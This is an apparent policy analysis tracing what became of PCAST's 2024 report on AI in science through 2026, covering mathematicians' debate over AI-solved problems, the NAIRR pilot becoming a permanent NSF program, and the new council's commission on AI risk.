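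Early coverage of the report was favorable. *New Reports on AI and Scientific Discovery* (2024), from CNI, a digital scholarship coalition, called it important. *PCAST Report on AI Features Social Sciences* (2024), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies, welcomed the attention to its members' fields. McKenzie's news account, *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2024), stressed the council's view that AI should support human scientists, not replace them. Two years later, a group of leading mathematicians, including Tao, publicly questioned the value of faster discovery. They were addressing AI companies, but their objections also apply to the council's argument.

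### AI as an assistant, two years later

In 2024, PCAST described AI tools as "quite weak" at creativity, analysis and strategic thinking. It thought the full replacement of people in real-world work was mostly in the far future, and it expected human scientists to keep directing research.

In mathematics, this account of AI's abilities was out of date by 2026. Futurism reported OpenAI's announcement that AI had "autonomously solved" a prominent open problem. In June, The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) still described tools that performed unevenly when mathematicians used them. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reports that AI then solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics in early September. A week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics,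 issued a joint declaration. The text, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, acknowledges that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many areas of the subject.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to automation. As Tao told the council in 2024, formal verification can confirm a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. By contrast, a laboratory still has to make and test a new battery material. The results in mathematics contradict the council's view of AI's creativity but support its advice to pair AI with an independent check, though software can now do part of the checking that the council expected of human experts.

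The council wanted people in charge largely because AI was unreliable, whereas the medallists argued that even correct answers could do harm. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's account of the declaration, they argued that solving a famous problem matters chiefly because people usually find new ideas along the way, which others then simplify, teach and apply. They said companies that treat such problems as tests of their models have rushed out answers without explaining the new methods or crediting earlier work. They also worried about the training of students, who learn to do research by working through problems themselves.

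Mathematicians were already seeing some of these effects. Sang-il Oum of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science told 정 in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026) that more papers were coming from people who had used a language model to solve a small problem without understanding the mathematics. Perlmutter had warned the council about much the same thing.

PCAST had anticipated some of these concerns. It wanted young scientists to keep doing research without AI, hoped for better tools to credit sources, and said the aim should not be to automate as much as possible. But it generally treated faster discovery as a benefit. That makes more sense for medicine than for pure mathematics, since a new antibiotic can save lives even if nobody fully understands how AI found it, while a proof that nobody understands offers mathematicians much less. 정 reported that the medallists nevertheless saw their complaint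 as part of a larger problem that also affected other sciences and society.

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within about a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding had always changed. Nguyen noted that some proofs by people already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and suggested that groups of mathematicians could interpret AI's work as they do these proofs. Nguyen's employer builds AI systems and has an interest in the debate. Under this proposal, people would have a smaller role than the council expected, because they would interpret finished results rather than direct the research.

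Mathematicians and the council were closer on who should control the computers. In June 2026, Tao endorsed the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Its signers told governments not to believe the industry's hype, a warning that results in the following months made partly outdated. The Next Web reported that they also called for public investment in computing as an alternative to companies' systems. The council had made much the same case for the NAIRR.

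## What happened to the advice, 2024 to 2026

The council's first recommendation, to expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), had the clearest result. By late 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) was making the NAIRR's small pilot permanent. Officials also later met the council's broad request for joint research, but only parts of its other three recommendations. A recommendation counts here as met if officials later did what it asked, even if they had other reasons. They certainly had other reasons to expand the NAIRR, because Congress had started the project before Biden's council existed.

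### Where the NAIRR came from

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NSF to form a task force with OSTP to study the idea and draw up a plan. The task force began in June 2021, three months before Biden named PCAST's members. According to NSF, it had 12 experts, four each from government, universities and private organizations. One was Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at PCAST's hearing on AI two years later.

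The result was the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). It proposed that one federal agency house the resource and an independent organization run it day to day. Supercomputing centers, cloud companies and data archives would supply the services, and researchers would reach them all through one website. Legally protected data would be kept in a separate secure zone. The task force wanted enough computing at the start to give 50,000 researchers 1,000 hours each, and three times as much later.

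It also proposed two ways to allocate the resources, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023). Federal agencies would each have a quota to award. The operator would award the rest through peer review, with separate tracks for small start-up projects and large ones.

The task force put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years, with $450 million in the first year and $440 million in each of the others. In its 2024 report, PCAST credited the task force with an estimate "on the order of $500 million per year over six years," which comes to $3 billion. PCAST had probably just rounded up, but its total is about $400 million higher.

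Arati Prabhakar, by then head of OSTP and a co-chair of PCAST, co-signed the letter that presented the plan to Biden and Congress, and called the NAIRR "a foundational investment." She had publicly backed the NAIRR more than a year before the council did.

### How the pilot shares out computing

The task force had suggested a pilot to help researchers while the government built the full system. Biden gave NSF 90 days to start one, and it opened on January 24, 2024, four days early and three months before PCAST reported.

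Congress had appropriated no money specifically for the NAIRR when the council wrote its report, so the pilot depended on contributions from agencies and companies. The Energy Department offered time on its Summit supercomputer, and NASA and the Agriculture Department offered data. NVIDIA promised support worth $30 million, mostly computing, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Those were the largest company contributions with a stated value, and together they equal less than two months of the task force's proposed spending on resources. A later partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, added one million hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors, according to NSF.

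Researchers find these resources through a shared website, and NSF coordinates the allocations. David Baker, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at the University of Washington, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Doctoral students at the University of Utah used another system to test whether compressed language models, which need less computing power, remain accurate and reliable. PCAST had hoped the NAIRR would support this kind of work on smaller models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes another project, in which researchers trained a model to recognize insects, weeds and plant diseases.

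Some donors limited what their gifts could support. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change, while OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI's safety and social effects. Such limits give companies some influence over which questions researchers can study, a drawback that public funding would reduce.

NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and AMD all contributed, and each had an executive in the PCAST working group that recommended expanding the NAIRR. The task force had mentioned recruitment and joint research as possible benefits to partners, so the council's endorsement was not entirely disinterested. But the case for the NAIRR does not depend on those companies, since the task force and many university scientists had already made it.

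The White House planned an event for May 6, 2024, to mark both the pilot's first release of computing resources to researchers and the publication of the council's report, according to WKNO (2024), a public radio station in Memphis. NSF had prepared that release while the council was still writing, so the joint event does not show that one led to the other.

### From a pilot to a permanent program

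President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the pilot, in January 2025, but an NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop that the pilot was still running. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF continued it and invited proposals for a center to run a lasting version. NSF called this a "critical, initial step" toward a sustainable national program.

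In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center won the job, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas center, had served on the task force. NSF will pay $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The two centers will operate the website, train users, coordinate the organizations that supply resources and gradually take over functions from the pilot.

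By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, according to NSF. Bruch's count of about 900 is higher because it includes educators. Thirteen federal agencies besides NSF were taking part.

This was still much smaller than the task force's plan. The new center's award averages $7 million a year, while the task force budgeted about $60 million a year for the same role, excluding computers. NSF is paying for some large machines separately. The Daily Texan (2026) reports that NSF plans to spend nearly half a billion dollars on Horizon, a supercomputer at the University of Texas, including $72 million in fiscal 2026. Stanzione expects NAIRR users to need that facility, but Horizon is a general research machine with its own budget.

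The purpose of the NAIRR has also changed. One of the task force's four goals was to increase the diversity of people in AI research, and PCAST wanted officials to share resources "broadly and equitably." NSF now speaks of expanding the AI workforce and strengthening American leadership.

Congress has not put the program into law. Senators introduced a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in July 2023. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but that Congress ended without passing it. In the next Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, sponsored a new House bill. The committee approved it 29 to 0. *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (House Science Committee, 2026), a page dated June 22, lists committee passage as the bill's latest step.

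Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version on April 29, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Their bill would give NSF a year to establish the NAIRR, but BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists it as still in committee. Neither chamber appeared to have held a final vote by early December. Until Congress acts, a future administration can shrink or close the NAIRR more easily than it could if the program were required by law.

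PCAST's recommendation was partly adopted, since the NAIRR grew and became permanent but did not reach its planned size. PCAST did not originate the recommendation; MeriTalk observed at the time that many officials and legislators had recently called for full funding too. NSF did not mention PCAST when it announced the new center, and presented the move as consistent with Trump's AI Action Plan. PCAST's endorsement may have helped the NAIRR keep its supporters in Congress, but the bill's sponsors had begun work before PCAST reported.

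### The other four recommendations

| What PCAST recommended | Closest later action | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| Give approved researchers secure access to more federal data | NSF awards for research data systems; a House bill on preparing federal data for AI | In part |
| Fund research that joins universities, companies and government | NAIRR partnerships; an NSF competition for regional AI hubs | Yes, though the request was broad |
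| Consider requiring plans for responsible AI use; keep funding research on trustworthy AI | Continued work on trustworthy AI, but no clear evidence of required plans | In part |
| Let scientists try new ways of working with AI, and credit a wider range of work | The Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science; a White House report on science | In part |

**Federal data.** In July 2026 NSF awarded $83 million for systems that help researchers use scientific data with AI, according to CHTC (2026), a computing center at the University of Wisconsin. A related NSF program is meant to make existing scientific data sets more useful. Both serve the council's broader aim, but neither provides access to closed government records, such as health data, which was the council's main request. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department are exploring secure access through part of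 the NAIRR, but they began before the council reported.

The House Science Committee also approved a bill that would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data to train AI models. Members amended it to make the guidelines follow privacy law. Agencies would still decide whether to release their data, and the bill would make the data they released easier to use.

**Joint research.** In August 2026, NSF opened a roughly $100 million competition for about ten regional AI hubs, with proposals due on November 4. The hubs will bring together universities, governments, companies and charities. Most of the money is for staff rather than processors, according to *NSF 26-513 Opens a Second AI Hub Competition* (2026), a post from the grant-writing service Granted. The hubs fit the council's advice, but that advice is broad enough to cover almost any partnership between a university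 and a company.

At a PCAST meeting in July 2024, Amy McGovern, a computer scientist at the University of Oklahoma, called for a weather forecasting center run jointly by agencies, universities and companies. She pointed out that PCAST had already issued a report on the idea, but nobody had made it happen.

**Responsible use.** The council's most concrete proposal was that funding agencies consider requiring a plan from every researcher who uses AI. There is no clear evidence that any agency adopted the requirement. Support for research on trustworthy AI continued, and one of the NAIRR's stated goals is to advance AI "interpretability, security and trust." In June 2026 the House committee approved a bill under which NIST would develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models. The templates could help scientists judge a model, but would not require them to explain how they will use it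 or who will check the results.

**AI assistants and credit.** The Genesis Mission gives federal backing to AI-driven discovery, and the San Diego center says its work on the NAIRR supports the program. *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), a White House science policy report published in July, includes a section titled "New Forms of Collaboration and Credit." PCAST had similarly urged universities and journals to reward people who build good data sets. The shared topic is only weak evidence that PCAST influenced the report, and the report does not by itself change how universities promote scientists or how agencies award grants.

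PCAST does not appear in NSF's announcement of the NAIRR center, which also covers its data and hub programs, or in the House committee's summary of the bills. Staff may still have read the council's report, but no public acknowledgment links it to these actions.

### The council's last advice on AI

PCAST returned to AI several times before Biden left office. In July 2024 it discussed a letter on hiring more scientists and engineers into government. Its working group wanted agencies to copy the faster methods developed for a recent drive to recruit AI specialists. Zuber noted that agencies already had the authority to speed up hiring and that some used it regularly, and she asked how to encourage the others. Dan Arvizu, who presented the letter, said that some agencies found the process too complex and that the group wanted to spell out when they could use each of the hundreds of separate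 hiring authorities.

In slides for a public meeting that November, PCAST (2024) welcomed four senators' bipartisan call for $32 billion a year in non-defense AI research. It also showed how caps on federal spending had stalled research budgets.

The council held its final meeting on January 10, 2025. *Biden's PCAST Offers Parting Ideas on S&T Opportunities* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said AI and robots could help scientists get answers many times faster and free them from tedious laboratory work. Terence Tao saw a chance for more people to take part in research. In ecology, for example, AI could organize reports from the public that were once too messy to use.

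PCAST's farewell letter, *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025), appeared a few days later. The members wrote that they had "particularly enjoyed" discussing AI with Biden, and praised him for putting its use "on the right track." They expected AI and automation to speed up discovery, and thought nuclear power would be essential to meeting AI's demand for electricity. They complained that Congress had not funded research at the level Biden requested. Zuber signed as a co-chair, along with Prabhakar, Frances Arnold and the other members.

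In their farewell letter, the council's members wrote that officials had implemented their recommendations on semiconductors and biological manufacturing, and that the Department of Homeland Security was advancing the goals they had set for protecting critical systems. They made no such claim about AI. They described the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the executive order as the administration's work, and mentioned their own report separately. Because a farewell letter is a natural place to take credit, the omission suggests that the members did not think they had shaped either document. They may have left the credit to the president out of courtesy, but they took credit on the other subjects.

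### What ended with Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within a week of the letter's release. This withdrew Biden's instructions to officials, including the one on reporting by developers of the most powerful models. It could not undo completed work, such as PCAST's report, and it did not change the status of the Blueprint or the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, since neither depended on the order.

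Programs that officials could justify on other grounds had a good chance of surviving. The NAIRR pilot had support from both parties and ran largely on contributed resources. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, also continued, but by November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which raised concerns about its independence.

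### PCAST under Trump

Trump established his own council in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177, but he did not appoint its first members until March 25, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). For those 14 months, the council had no appointed members to follow up on its predecessor's advice or offer their own.

Its first major assignment on AI came that autumn from a White House task force on the technology. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports. The council is to examine three areas:

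- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- control of AI models and accountability for them

The task force is therefore asking Trump's council about risks that Biden's council covered briefly or set aside when AI was far less capable.

There was no sign of the new report by early December 2026. The task force has 120 days for its own work, which would end around February 12, 2027, if the count began at the October meeting. It had already started on cybersecurity without the council's advice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the task force discussed in November how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI, a month before the law that supports sharing cyberthreat information was due to expire.
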